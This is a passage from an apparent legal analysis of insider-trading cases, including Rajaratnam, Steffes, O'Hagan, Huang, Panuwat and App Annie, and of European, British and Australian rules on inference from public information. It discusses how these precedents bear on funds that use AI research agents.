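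The jury convicted Rajaratnam on all 14 counts on 11 May. He asked the trial judge, Richard Holwell, to set the verdict aside. Holwell (2011) refused in *United States v. Rajaratnam*, after examining the defence stock by stock.

Some of the mosaic for the internet company Akamai was public. Investors knew that competitors were putting pressure on the business, and Goldman's analysts recommended selling. On 24 July 2008, Danielle Chiesi, who worked at another hedge fund, told Rajaratnam that her contact said Akamai would lower its earnings guidance. He replied that nobody expected that, and over the next few days he tripled his bet against the shares. Akamai announced the cut on 30 July. Holwell answered the defence by saying that prosecutors had to show that Rajaratnam took into account what only he and Chiesi knew, even if he also considered public information.

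The defence also argued that the press had already covered a wireless venture between Sprint and Clearwire, in which the chipmaker Intel was investing. Rajiv Goel, a friend at Intel, had told Rajaratnam the size of each investor's stake. When the *Wall Street Journal* ran a story about the venture, Rajaratnam's brother complained on a recorded call that they couldn't "catch a break", but also noticed that the article left out the stakes. Holwell thought a jury could reasonably conclude that the brothers still knew something the market didn't. An agent that tries to clear a finding by locating a news story on the same subject should therefore check that the story contains the same details, since coverage of a deal doesn't make its unreported terms public.

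An economist for the defence, Gregg Jarrell, testified that Goel's information couldn't have been material because Clearwire's share price had barely moved on the official announcement in May 2008. But Goel had passed on the information in March, and Jarrell hadn't studied the March prices. The flat price in May could equally mean that important news had already leaked out. Anyone using price moves to test materiality, as a fund might when reviewing its agent's past findings, has to start from the day the information arrived.

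The argument closest to a pure mosaic defence concerned ATI, a company that the chipmaker AMD bought in 2006. Galleon's staff had recommended ATI before the announcement, and Holwell agreed that the evidence of this was extensive. But he held that it made no difference, because prosecutors needed to prove only that inside information was one reason for the purchase, even if Rajaratnam had other good ones.

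Some of the research was also for show. Adam Smith, a Galleon portfolio manager, testified for the government that Rajaratnam had asked him for emails giving a reason other than the takeover for buying ATI. On a recorded call about another company, Rajaratnam told two colleagues how to create "an e-mail trail". An agent could produce a far more convincing trail in a few minutes, with forty public sources and a valuation. A research file is useful as evidence only if it shows when the fund obtained each source and when it decided to trade.

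Rajaratnam also argued, without success, that Smith's reports might have looked like a "routine channel check", the industry term for questioning a company's suppliers and distributors. But Smith was getting merger news from an investment banker and sending emails in which "Eyes" stood for the names of the two merging companies.

Rajaratnam got 11 years in prison and more than $63 million in fines and fees, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court upholds hedge fund manager's conviction* (2013). Most of his appeal was about the wiretap. Holwell had found that the government showed reckless disregard for the truth when it applied for the wiretap, but the Second Circuit disagreed and upheld the use of the recordings as evidence.

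The rest of the appeal, which concerned a jury instruction, matters more for research agents. Holwell had told the jury that it could convict if the inside information "was a factor, however small" in the decision to buy. Rajaratnam wanted a closer causal link, but the appeals court upheld the instruction in June 2013 (JD Supra). A year later, the Supreme Court declined to hear his argument that inside information should have to be a substantial factor (SCOTUSblog, *Rajaratnam v. United States*).

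Suppose the agent's thirty-nine clean inputs point to restaurant revenue 3.8% above consensus, and the finance director's remark moves the estimate to 4.0%. The fund would have bought the shares at either figure, but under the Galleon instruction the remark was still a factor, so the fund can't rely on the other thirty-nine. Holwell quoted an earlier decision to the effect that material information can't lie idle in a human brain. An engineer can rerun an agent without the transcript and see what it recommends, which nobody could do with Rajaratnam. Getting the same recommendation would help show that the remark had little influence, but a small influence was enough to convict. It is safer to keep the remark away from the agent.

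None of this shows the mosaic theory is dead, as Davidowitz suspected it was. The jury had good evidence that particular facts were material and came from insiders breaching their duties, and the theory never covered facts like those. A case in which people worked out a secret from small signs would be a better test of the theory.

### The Florida rail yard

Florida East Coast Industries owned a freight railway between Jacksonville and Miami. In December 2006 its board hired Morgan Stanley to find a buyer, and from mid-March 2007 at least ten prospective bidders visited. On most working days until 3 April, the company drove them by minibus round its properties, including a rail yard.

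According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2010), two employees concluded that the railway was for sale. Its chief financial officer asked Gary Griffiths, the chief mechanical officer, for a list of every locomotive, freight car, trailer and container, with values. She had never asked him for one before. He knew about the tours and took the visitors for investment bankers. Yard workers asked him whether the company was for sale and what would happen to their jobs. His nephew Cliff Steffes, a trainman at another yard, heard the same worries and knew about the visitors in business dress. The SEC noted that Griffiths dealt every day with the railway's president, who knew about the sale, but it didn't allege that the president had told him.

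The SEC accused the two men of tipping their relatives. On 26 March Cliff made a 29-minute call to his father's house, and the next evening his father, Rex C. Steffes, spoke to Griffiths for 21 minutes. The day after that, Rex bought shares worth $397,508. He went on to invest about $1.14 million in 33 days, although he had never held more than $275,000 in one company in the previous three years. He also gave each of his three sons $10,000 to buy options. Cliff put in nearly all his liquid savings. On 8 May the company announced that the investment firm Fortress would buy it for $3.5 billion, and the shares rose 14.5%. The family and some business associates made more than $1 million.

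In *S.E.C. v. Steffes*, Dow (2011) denied the defendants' request to dismiss the case. According to Midpage, the defendants had objected that phone records don't reveal what anyone discussed and that the information wasn't clearly material, but the judge found the allegations plausible taken together. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. So the ruling supports the idea that a valuation request, some tours and yard gossip can together amount to MNPI, even if no single item would.

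On 27 January 2014, after a nine-day trial, a jury cleared Rex and his three sons. Griffiths had settled before the trial, agreeing in April 2012 to pay a $120,000 penalty without admitting or denying that he had tipped Rex (SEC's *Litigation Release No. 21678* (2010), in a later update). Rex's brother Robert had also settled, for about $226,000 in repaid profits, interest and penalties.

The verdict doesn't show why the SEC lost. In a civil case the SEC has to prove each element more likely than not, and the jury must find for the defendants if any one is unproven. Juries ordinarily don't give reasons. These jurors may have thought that the signs were too vague to be material, that Griffiths and Cliff never passed them on, or that the family honestly saw nothing wrong. The verdict protects those four people from those charges, but it doesn't bind any other court. Dow's ruling, which favored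 the SEC, doesn't bind other courts either, but lawyers can cite its reasoning. The settlement establishes even less, because people settle weak cases to avoid the cost of a trial.

In JD Supra's *Two Thoughts about the Jury Verdict in SEC v. Steffes*, one lawyer guesses that the jury just didn't find the conduct very unfair. To him it looked like "a bunch of dudes piecing together information and making a bet on it". His guess is plausible, but a fund shouldn't base a policy on it. SEC Actions' *Jury Rejects Aggressive SEC Insider Trading Claims* lists the case among several the SEC lost around that time, so the agency may also have been bringing weak cases.

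The mosaic theory fits Griffiths badly because he was an officer of the railway, not an outside analyst. He had signed a code of conduct that barred trading on undisclosed merger news, and he received the valuation request because of his job. If his conclusion was material, he had an insider's duty to disclose it or refrain from trading the shares. A bystander with a camera on a public road could have counted the same minibuses and traded freely. Similarly, an AI agent that schedules maintenance inside the railway would have had access to the valuation request and the tour bookings, so a trade on its inference would raise the same problem as a trade by Griffiths. An outside fund's agent that detected the minibuses on a public camera would be in the same position as the bystander.

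### Inference under European, British and Australian law

The bystander is safe in the United States because he breaches no duty and deceives nobody. Other countries don't generally require a breach of duty, so they need another way to protect him.

An agent that follows public records of private flights might find that a large restaurant group's jet has landed five times in a month at the small airport nearest our chain's head office, and that a public traffic camera shows cars from the airport arriving at the office each time. If the agent puts the chance of a takeover at 40% and the fund buys the chain's shares, the trade is lawful in the United States, however material the conclusion is. Even Rule 14e-3, which doesn't require a breach of duty in tender offer cases, applies only to information that came from the bidder, the target or somebody working for them.

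The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation forbids anyone, even a bystander, to trade on inside information if they know or ought to know that they have it. The legality of a trade therefore depends on whether the agent's conclusion is inside information, meaning precise, nonpublic and likely to move the price significantly. Under Recital 28, research and estimates based on publicly available data are not inside information per se, and trading on them is not automatically an offence. The takeover inference should be safe if the flight records and the camera are open to the public. But a recital is a nonbinding aid to interpreting the regulation, and "per se" leaves room for exceptions.

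Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority gives more practical guidance. It counts towards information being public if people can get it by analysing other public information, or by observation without infringing anyone's privacy, property or confidentiality. This applies even if only somebody with unusual money or skill could do it, which helps an agent that watches thousands of cameras. In the guidance's example, a train passenger who sees a factory on fire and tells his broker to sell the owner's shares is using public information. The criminal statute, the Criminal Justice Act 1993, also treats information derived from public information as public, and it allows for facts that people can get only by diligence, by observation or for a fee. The agent's flight records would pass even if the fund had bought them, but a feed from a camera inside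 the company's own car park, reached with a guessed password, would not.

Section 1042C of Australia's Corporations Act comes closest to a direct rule on inference. Information is generally available if it consists of "readily observable matter", or if somebody has made it known in a way likely to reach investors and a reasonable time has passed. Deductions, conclusions and inferences from such material are generally available too. A jet on a runway is readily observable, and so presumably are the signals it broadcasts, which anyone with a cheap receiver can pick up. A pattern that only software could find may not be readily observable, but the agent's best argument is that it doesn't need to be, because it is an inference from individual landings that are.

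These rules are narrower than the American mosaic theory. They protect conclusions drawn from public material, while the mosaic theory also allows analysts to use some immaterial nonpublic facts. Suppose a receptionist at the chain's head office mentions to an analyst that the visitors asked for a larger meeting room, and this raises the agent's estimate from 40% to 60%. An American court would ask whether the remark was material or whether she breached a duty for a personal benefit, and the fund would probably not be liable. In Australia, the 60% estimate no longer rests wholly on generally available information, so the inference provision doesn't clearly cover it. Recital 28 and the British rule on derived information have the same gap. The fund could still argue that its conclusion isn't precise enough, or that the public evidence alone would have led to the same trade. An agent working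 across these markets should be able to show which of its conclusions rest on public sources alone.

### When the research itself is the secret

Recital 28 also contains an exception. Even research based entirely on public sources may be inside information until it is published, if the market routinely expects it and it helps to set prices, or if it carries the views of a recognised commentator.

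MacCallum's day in Rochester shows why. After he told his trading desk that he was dropping Bausch & Lomb, a garbled version reached the market, and the shares had already fallen 7 points by two o'clock, when Schuman came out of a bank board meeting. Other news was also pushing the price down, but advance knowledge of an analyst's change of mind was still valuable. MacCallum was free to form his opinion, but a colleague who heard it and sold his own shares before the firm's clients sold theirs would have been exploiting information that belonged to the firm.

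In American law, the misappropriation theory covers that colleague because he is using his employer's confidential information in breach of his duty to it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), a *Wall Street Journal* columnist had told brokers what his influential column would say before it was published. He had not wronged the companies he wrote about, and the columns contained no inside information from them. The Supreme Court divided evenly on the securities charges, which left those convictions standing, and unanimously upheld the mail and wire fraud convictions because the newspaper owned the contents and timing of its unpublished articles. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, also forbids a securities firm to adjust its trading positions based on advance knowledge of its own research reports.

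A hedge fund that never publishes has more freedom, because it may trade on its own research before anyone else sees it, but the people and systems around it don't share that freedom. An employee who reads the agent's takeover estimate in a shared folder and buys shares for a personal account is taking the fund's information. The same could be true of a contractor who maintains the agent, or someone at the model's supplier who can read its logs, if they trade on the estimate while bound to confidentiality. The risk is greater at a bank that both publishes research and trades. If one agent drafts a report downgrading the restaurant chain and the agent managing the bank's own positions can search the drafts, the second agent may sell before the report goes out, even if no employee has opened the file.

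## Capital One and Medivation: an employer's information used to trade in other companies

In *Carpenter*, the justices divided evenly over whether the columnist had committed securities fraud by misusing his newspaper's secrets. They settled the question ten years later in the case of James O'Hagan, a partner at the Minneapolis law firm Dorsey & Whitney. In July 1988 Grand Metropolitan, a London company, hired the firm to help with a possible tender offer for Pillsbury. O'Hagan did no work on the deal, but in August he began buying Pillsbury call options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. By the end of September he held 2,500 of them, apparently more than any other individual investor, and had also bought about 5,000 shares at just under $39 each. Grand Metropolitan announced its bid on 4 October, Pillsbury's shares rose to nearly $60, and O'Hagan made more than $4.3 million.

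O'Hagan's firm worked for the bidder, so he owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, and an appeals court threw out his convictions. Six Supreme Court justices disagreed in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) and adopted the misappropriation theory. Justice Ginsburg wrote for them that O'Hagan had committed fraud by pretending to be loyal to his firm and its client while secretly using their information for himself. She thought it made "scant sense" to punish a lawyer for trading if his firm represented the target but not if it represented the bidder.

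O'Hagan also pointed out that newspapers had reported Grand Metropolitan's interest in Pillsbury that August. The justices left that argument to the lower court. Ginsburg thought his kind of advantage was unfair because other investors can't overcome it "with research or skill". Other investors can overcome the advantage of a fund whose agent reads more filings than anyone else.

### Who owes a duty to a source

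Under Ginsburg's reasoning, the fraud is complete only when someone trades without telling the source. A trader who tells the source first has deceived nobody, so section 10(b) doesn't apply to him, though the source may still sue him for disloyalty under state law. If he owes a duty to two parties, such as a law firm and its client, he has to tell both. Ginsburg accepted that an authorised trade can affect the market in the same way as a secret one, and that section 10(b), which bans deception, therefore solves only part of the problem. Tender offers are an exception because, in the SEC's view, a bidder who lets an adviser trade on its plans may itself break Rule 14e-3.

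An employee normally already owes the duty as the employer's agent. For other people, the SEC wrote Rule 10b5-2 in 2000, titled *Duties of trust or confidence in misappropriation insider trading cases* in the Code of Federal Regulations, which gives a non-exhaustive list of situations that create a duty. A person who agrees to keep information confidential has a duty. So does a person who receives information from someone with whom they habitually share confidences, if they should know that the other expects secrecy. Information from a spouse, parent, child or sibling also creates a duty, unless the recipient can show that the two of them had no expectation of secrecy.

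An agent could come across any of these. A portfolio manager might paste in something his wife said about her job at the restaurant chain. If the text didn't mention her name or their relationship, it would look like any other tip. The agent might also accept a confidentiality agreement to get into a data room, the online collection of documents that a company opens to possible buyers.

Courts have disagreed about whether a promise to keep information secret is enough to make trading on it illegal, since someone who promises only not to disclose information can trade on it without breaking that promise. Many contracts avoid the problem by also forbidding any use of the information except for a stated purpose. An agent that summarises a contract should therefore record the limits on disclosure separately from the limits on use.

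### The fraud analyst's searches

Nan Huang was a data analyst at Capital One, then the fourth-largest credit card issuer in the United States. Its customers charged $225 billion to their cards in 2014, and a database called Teradata recorded every purchase. Huang's job was to look for fraud in individual cardholders' transactions. Instead he wrote code that added up purchases by merchant, ran thousands of searches, and used the totals to make more than 2,000 trades in retail companies' securities. According to the appeal opinion, *SEC v. Bonan Huang, et al* (Shwartz, 2017), Capital One fired him on 16 January 2015 for violating its confidentiality policies. He flew home to China the next day, and the SEC sued him later that week.

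Before the trial, Huang conceded that the data was nonpublic, that he had no business reason to search for it, that he traded on it and that he knew he was violating Capital One's policies. The company had also trained him in insider trading law. That left the jury mainly to decide whether the data was material, so the case is a rare example of materiality argued almost on its own.

Huang's login let him run the searches, so he didn't need to hack anything. A bank's internal agent could have the same access, and the database would return the totals even if the agent had no proper reason to search for them. The agent would need to know why the bank had given it access.

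Removing customers' names doesn't make a company's data public either. Huang's lawyers wanted to ask potential jurors whether they held Capital One cards, in case any felt he had taken their personal information. The trial judge refused because Huang had used only merchant totals, which revealed nothing about any one cardholder. The totals were still Capital One's confidential information.

### From card spending to a revenue forecast

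Huang's spreadsheets show how he worked out retailers' revenue from Capital One card spending. He argued that this was impossible because the cards accounted for an average of only 2.4% of the retailers' sales. But for each retailer, he compared past card spending with reported revenue to find the share of sales that normally went through Capital One cards. At the end of a quarter, he divided the new card total by that share to estimate the retailer's revenue.

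Here is the same calculation for the restaurant chain, with invented numbers:

| Quarter | Capital One card spending | Revenue the chain reported | Card share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $12.0 million | $500 million | 2.40% |
| Second | $12.6 million | $520 million | 2.42% |
| Third | $12.2 million | $510 million | 2.39% |
| Fourth | $12.9 million | $540 million | 2.39% |

The average share is 2.40%. In the fifth quarter, customers spend $13.5 million on the cards, so projected revenue is $13.5 million ÷ 0.024 = $562.5 million. If analysts expect $545 million, the chain is about to beat their forecast by 3.2%. Companies usually announce revenue about 30 days after a quarter ends, so Huang had roughly a month to trade. He compared his projections with a compilation of leading analysts' forecasts to find companies likely to surprise the market.

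The method works because the share is steady, and its small size matters much less. At $30 a visit, $13.5 million is 450,000 purchases. If the standard deviation of the bills is also $30, chance differences between them would change the total by only about 1 ÷ √450,000, or 0.15%. A shift in who carries the card is a bigger risk. The analysts could be right only if the share had risen to 13.5 ÷ 545 = 2.48%, more than in any earlier quarter. That could happen if Capital One had just signed up many new customers, in which case the strong card spending would reflect growth at Capital One rather than at the restaurants.

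### What the jury heard about materiality

The SEC's main expert was Stephen Graham, one of its own financial analysts. He studied the files on Huang's computer, which contained projections for about 226 companies. According to the trial judge Kearney's summary in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Nan Huang*, the correlation between card spending and total revenue was above 0.5 for every company and above 0.75 for 132 of them. Graham testified that the two moved in "lockstep".

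High correlations like these are easier to get than they sound. Card spending and revenue both rise at Christmas, and both grow as a chain opens branches, so they would move together even if the card data revealed nothing that analysts had missed. Graham's second test was better suited to that question. He ran a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several variables, with analysts' reports as one variable and card spending as another. In simplified form it looks like this:

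revenue = a + b × (analysts' forecast) + c × (card spending) + error

If *c* is clearly different from zero, card spending helps explain revenue even after accounting for the forecast. Graham said the regression was further evidence that the data had predictive power. Kearney's ruling doesn't give the size of the effect, which would show how much Huang knew that the analysts didn't.

Huang's expert replied that correlation alone can't establish that one thing predicts or causes another. He didn't dispute that the card data correlated with revenue, but he found in his own tests that it couldn't accurately predict changes in the companies' share prices. His point about prices was reasonable, because a chain can beat its revenue forecast and still disappoint investors with its profits. But Kearney held that the SEC didn't have to show that the information moved prices, and investors plainly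 care about a revenue surprise.

Graham conceded on cross-examination that he hadn't studied the total mix of information on the day of each trade. He said the analysts' reports already covered "pretty much everything". Huang's lawyers argued that the SEC should have proved what investors knew about each company on each trading day. Kearney refused to require this, or to require testimony from a "reasonable investor". Both judges treated Huang's behaviour as evidence. Graham estimated that Huang had made a return of 12,929% in three years, which implies that Huang started with about $11,000.

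The lawyers also cited an earlier case in which an appeals court found that an undisclosed reserve for bad loans, equal to 0.54% of the manufacturer Westinghouse's net income, was immaterial. That percentage was roughly how much the reserve would reduce profit, whereas Huang's 2.4% was the size of a sample, and a good sample of that size can indicate what the other 97.6% looks like. An agent that discards small fractions as immaterial needs to check whether the fraction describes the size of an effect or the size of a sample.

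The verdict is a limited guide to other data sets. The appeal judges marked their opinion not precedential, so it doesn't bind later courts. They also had to take the evidence in the light most favourable to the SEC, and asked only whether a reasonable jury could have believed Graham. Kearney had told the jurors that they could draw an adverse inference against Huang on materiality, so they may not have relied on the statistics alone. The jurors also needed to agree on only one illegal trade. The case shows that a jury may find a small sample material, but another jury could decide differently about a sample of the same size.

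Huang had to repay far more than his estimated net profit because he offered no figures of his own. Graham put that profit at about $1.48 million, but a second SEC witness, Matthew Cain, added up only the profitable trades and got $4,403,545. Courts normally base repayment on net profit. Huang's lawyer disputed Graham's figure, said he had "no idea" what the right one was, and proposed no other method, so the court ordered Huang to repay Cain's total. The court added $288,965 in interest and a penalty of $8,807,090, twice the repayment (SEC, 2016). The total was $13.5 million, about nine times Graham's estimate. The SEC didn't have to find the people who had lost money by trading with Huang, and the Supreme Court has since confirmed that the agency can collect illegal gains without identifying victims first, according to Law360's *SEC Disgorgement Powers Stay Intact After High Court Fight*.

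### Does Huang's case undermine the mosaic theory?

In its release on Regulation FD, the SEC let companies give an analyst an immaterial fact even if it completes a material picture. In Huang's case, the judges considered a small piece of information together with years of public revenue figures and found that it revealed a great deal. A court that treated the branch manager's comment about slow Tuesdays the same way might find it material too, if it was the last fact an agent needed. Some fact always completes the picture, so this method could make the mosaic theory useless.

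One way to reconcile the two is to look at how much each fact helps an ordinary investor predict. Public information always belongs to the total mix, so it was correct to consider Huang's totals alongside it. Anyone with the chain's card total and its old reports could do Huang's division in a minute. The comment about Tuesdays helps only an analyst who has already built an elaborate model.

An agent could measure this by checking how much a new fact improves a forecast made from public data. Suppose that forecast is usually wrong by 3%. Adding the card total reduces the error to 1%, while adding the comment reduces it to 2.95%. Only the card total looks material. But many facts would fall in between, and courts have refused to set a threshold. Huang had to repay about $300,000 in profits from 94 of the 226 companies, although Graham found no statistically significant relationship for those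 94. Shwartz noted that Huang had made projections for them too, and that reasonable investors sometimes act on evidence that isn't statistically significant.

The breach of duty is a clearer difference. Huang admitted taking his employer's data against its rules, while the SEC's release was about analysts who get facts from officials with authority to speak for the company. A fund that breached no duty, for example by counting trucks from a public road, could trade on an even better forecast than Huang's. If a Capital One employee learns at work that one restaurant's card machine was broken for an afternoon and sells the chain's shares, the employee has probably broken the bank's rules. But the sale isn't insider trading, because no reasonable investor would care about the machine.

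The hundred branch managers are still hard to classify, even if a fund pays them for their figures and each breaches a duty by answering. The SEC would cite Huang's case to argue that a court should judge the figures together, because Capital One's totals were also sums of purchases that no investor would have cared about individually. That argument seems strong, because the SEC tolerated immaterial disclosures so that companies could talk normally to analysts, and that reason doesn't apply to paid leaks. But Huang had downloaded finished totals for each company, so the judges didn't have to decide whether separate figures should be judged together.

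### Why licensed card data can be lawful

If Capital One had sold the same totals to a fund, knowing that the fund would trade on them, the trades would probably have been legal, even though the data would be just as nonpublic and just as useful for predicting revenue. The fund would have Capital One's permission, and under the reasoning in *O'Hagan*, a trader with the source's permission deceives nobody.

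Permission has to come from everyone who is owed a duty. A card issuer learns what its customers spend. A payment processor, which handles card payments for shops and restaurants, learns what a restaurant chain takes in and may have promised the chain to keep that secret. If the processor sells those figures anyway, the fund has a licence from the processor but not the chain's consent. Data suppliers can also mislead customers about what their data contains, as the analytics company App Annie did.

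A signed data licence doesn't necessarily allow a firm to trade on the data. A bank's marketing department might license card data to decide where to open branches, under a contract that forbids any other use. If the bank's trading agent finds the file on a shared drive, the bank has no right to trade on the data, even though it paid for it. The agent can find that out only if the licence is stored with the file.

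### Medivation's sale and Incyte's shares

Huang's totals came from sales by the companies he traded in, but Matthew Panuwat used information about one company to trade in another. In 2016 Panuwat, an executive at the biopharmaceutical company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was close to buying his employer. Minutes later he bought securities in Incyte, a company in the same industry that had no part in the deal. Lawyers call this shadow trading, which Proskauer's *Court Upholds SEC’s Victory in “Shadow Trading” Case* (2024) defines as trading in a company that isn't the direct subject of the inside information but whose share price the information may affect.

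News of one takeover can raise the share price of a similar company because investors think it more likely to be next. Suppose they initially see a 10% chance of a bid for the second company at a 40% premium. That possibility adds 0.10 × 40% = 4% to what the shares would otherwise be worth. If the first takeover doubles the chance to 20%, the addition becomes 8%, so the price should rise by a little under 4%. Someone who knows about the first takeover in advance can buy shares in the second company before the price rises.

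The two sides disagreed about whether this applied to Incyte. Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat* records that an SEC expert expected the Medivation news to have a positive "spillover effect" on Incyte's shares. A former co-worker of Panuwat's testified that the companies weren't competitors and that he wouldn't expect their shares to rise together. Panuwat said in recorded testimony that he couldn't recall why he had made the purchase. On the witness stand, he denied basing it on confidential information and said he hadn't thought "for one second" that he was breaking the law.

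In April 2024 the jury found him liable in the SEC's first shadow trading case. That September Judge William Orrick denied him a new trial and imposed a penalty of $321,197.40, three times his profit and the most the law allows, according to Freshfields. The profit was therefore about $107,000. Orrick also ordered him not to violate securities law again but turned down the SEC's request to bar him from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The Justice Department brought no criminal charges.

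Panuwat's lawyers argued that the SEC had inferred his intent mainly from the timing of the trade, according to Patterson Belknap's *Shadow Trading Court to Weigh Competing Post-Trial Motions*. They called it a fallacy to assume that because one thing follows another, the first caused the second. That objection is fair in general, but it's less persuasive when the gap is a few minutes and the trader can't say why he traded. An AI agent's log might record what else it was considering in those minutes, which could be evidence for or against the firm.

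### How new is shadow trading?

O'Hagan and Huang didn't work for the companies whose shares they bought either, so holding Panuwat to a duty he owed his employer isn't unusual. The link between the information and the shares is new. Grand Metropolitan's secret was a plan to buy Pillsbury, and Capital One's totals measured the retailers' own sales, but Medivation's secret was about Medivation, not Incyte. Rule 10b5-1 in the eCFR refers to information "about that security or issuer", which includes news of another company's sale only if "about" is read broadly. Still, a fact can be important to investors in two companies. Before the trial, Orrick ruled that a jury could find the Medivation information material even though, as Gibson Dunn (2024) stresses, Incyte wasn't its subject.

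The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* predicts that upholding the verdict would expand liability far beyond earlier theories. Patterson Belknap's *SEC Wins Shadow Trading Trial But Court Will Get a Second Look* reports one group's warning that the theory could create trading blackouts for whole industries. A bank with 30 confidential deals, each affecting ten similar companies, might have to restrict trading in as many as 300 stocks. The warning would be stronger if everyone with inside information owed a duty that covered every related company. But under the misappropriation theory, the trader must also have deceived the source of the information, so liability depends largely on what he had promised.

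Panuwat's appeal is largely about that promise. Medivation's policy barred employees from using its inside information to trade in its own securities or those of "another publicly traded company", including "significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers or competitors". Panuwat argued that the list was complete and that Incyte, which made different drugs for different cancers, wasn't on it. Orrick had decided that the word "including" introduced examples.

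The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 11 June 2026. Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that the judges were sceptical of both sides. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen thought the people who drafted the policy "knew what they were doing". She also suggested that, even if one of the jury instructions was wrong, the SEC could still win if there was any evidence that the companies competed. Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and thought the wording clearly favoured Panuwat.

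VanDyke also pressed the SEC on its other theory, that Medivation's entrusting Panuwat with the information was enough to create a duty. He asked which would prevail if the written policy allowed a trade and the general duty forbade it. If the general duty prevails, a firm that relies on its agent to read policies could find that the agent followed the written rules exactly and still made an illegal trade. VanDyke added that if the instructions had given the jury a legally wrong way to reach its verdict, the case would need a new trial, since nobody could know whether the jurors had relied on it. Akin thinks a new trial is probably the most that Panuwat can hope for. The court had not ruled by early December 2026.

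Shadow trading is a particular risk for research agents because they are good at finding connections between companies. Suppose a fund signs a confidentiality agreement with our restaurant chain to consider buying it, and puts the chain on its restricted list. The fund then asks its agent for the best trade in the restaurant industry, and the agent reads the deal file and recommends the chain's closest rival. A filter that looks only for the chain's name would let this through. If the agreement forbids using the information to trade in any company's shares, the fund can't make Panuwat's argument about the list, whatever the Ninth Circuit decides. If the agreement mentions only the chain, the fund has a better defence but could still lose. Until the court rules, it is safer to keep the deal file away from an agent that recommends trades in the same industry.

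An employee can also misuse an employer's secrets on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. The employee may know in advance that it will. In 2026 American authorities brought an insider trading case of this kind against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google employee, under the Commodity Exchange Act. *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, an article by lawyers in Law360, says the case may clarify how far the act applies to trading abroad. The commodities regulator modelled its main anti-fraud rule on Rule 10b-5, so deceiving an employer in order to trade can be illegal in these markets too.

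## App Annie: purchased data that broke its supplier's promises

Huang and Panuwat knew whose information they were using, but a fund that buys data from a vendor usually has only the vendor's word for where the data came from and what its original owners agreed to. App Annie, a San Francisco company that sold figures on how mobile apps were performing, misled its customers about both. Investors call such figures alternative data, which means data about companies from outside their filings, such as card spending and satellite images. App Annie's figures would be very useful to an agent forecasting revenue for our restaurant chain, which takes orders through an app.

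### What App Annie promised and what it did

App Annie had two products. Connect was a free tool that companies used to track their own apps' downloads, revenue and usage. In return, they gave App Annie their app store login details, which it used to collect the confidential figures directly. Intelligence was a paid subscription to estimates of how particular companies' apps were doing. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of App Annie Inc. and Bertrand Schmitt* (2021), more than 100 trading firms subscribed to Intelligence between late 2014 and mid-2018.

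Bertrand Schmitt, the co-founder and chief executive, understood that companies wouldn't sign up to Connect unless App Annie promised to keep their figures from third parties. App Annie therefore stated in its terms of service that it would make its estimates "from aggregated pools of information", so that nobody could identify a company's data. It told trading firms the same thing, and said that the companies had consented, that public companies' figures stayed out of its model, and that it regularly reviewed its compliance with the law on MNPI.

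Keeping that promise is hard when the product names each app. A model might learn from thousands of apps how public app store rankings correspond to downloads, then estimate the chain's downloads from its ranking. The estimate would hardly depend on the chain's own figures, but it would often be inaccurate. App Annie's selling point was that 80% to 90% of its estimates for top-ranked apps fell within 20% of the actual figures.

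App Annie also had the true figures on file. From at least 2014, engineers in Beijing looked up these figures and changed estimates by hand before subscribers received them. They concentrated on the apps that interested the highest-paying subscribers and didn't record their changes. Even so, by 2016 customers were leaving for more accurate competitors. The chief data scientist proposed rebuilding the model. Schmitt thought this would cost too much and take too long, and approved a step called "error-halving" instead. The chief data scientist refused to work on it, so the Beijing engineers introduced it gradually between March and June 2017 to keep subscribers from noticing.

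If the model's estimate for a Connect user's app missed the actual figure by more than a set percentage, error-halving moved the estimate halfway to the actual figure. Suppose the threshold was 20%, the chain's app took $8 million in a month, and the model's estimate was $12 million. The error is 50%, so App Annie would have sold this number:

sold estimate = (model estimate + actual figure) ÷ 2 = (12 + 8) ÷ 2 = $10 million

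That is still 25% too high and wouldn't look like a leak, but it now moves with the chain's real sales. If the app takes $9 million the next month and the model still estimates $12 million, the sold estimate rises to $10.5 million. The subscriber sees 5% growth that the model missed.

The claim about public companies was false too. Schmitt had agreed to a policy of excluding some of their figures, but nobody wrote it down until April 2017. The written version excluded an app's revenue only if it exceeded 5% of the company's total revenue, and it didn't restrict download or usage figures at all. The chain's app brings in $8 million a month, or $24 million a quarter, which is 4.4% of the chain's $545 million quarterly revenue, so all the app's figures would have gone into the model. Huang's trades showed that an even smaller share can be enough to predict a company's total revenue.

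App Annie stopped altering estimates and removed all public companies' data in June 2018, after learning that the SEC was investigating. Schmitt resigned as chief executive around the same time. The company eventually adopted the model its chief data scientist had proposed in 2016.

### Securities fraud without a trade

App Annie and Schmitt settled in September 2021 without admitting or denying the findings. The company paid $10 million. Schmitt paid $300,000 and accepted a three-year ban on serving as an executive or board member of any public company. The SEC (2021) said this was the first time it had charged an alternative data provider with securities fraud.

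The SEC charged App Annie and Schmitt under section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 with deceiving subscribers about how the company made its estimates and what controls it had. The assurances to subscribers were untrue because App Annie and Schmitt had also lied to the companies that supplied the figures. The SEC didn't accuse anyone of insider trading, so it didn't need to show that any particular estimate was MNPI or that a subscriber had made money from one.

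The SEC's case required a fraud "in connection with" the purchase or sale of securities, and App Annie hadn't bought or sold any. To show the connection, the SEC pointed to how App Annie marketed its estimates to trading firms. App Annie charged them more than other subscribers, told them that the estimates could "sharpen earnings forecasts", and gave them ideas for trading ahead of earnings announcements. Sidley's *SEC Fines Alternative Data Provider for Securities Fraud* finds some support for the SEC in *O'Hagan*, where the Supreme Court noted that the stolen information ordinarily got its value from its use in trading. It also cites a 2002 case about a broker who sold a client's securities and stole the proceeds.

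Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, objected on Twitter that the settlement stretched the requirement too far. Her objection seems reasonable, since O'Hagan and the broker had both made trades themselves. Because App Annie settled, no court ruled on the point.

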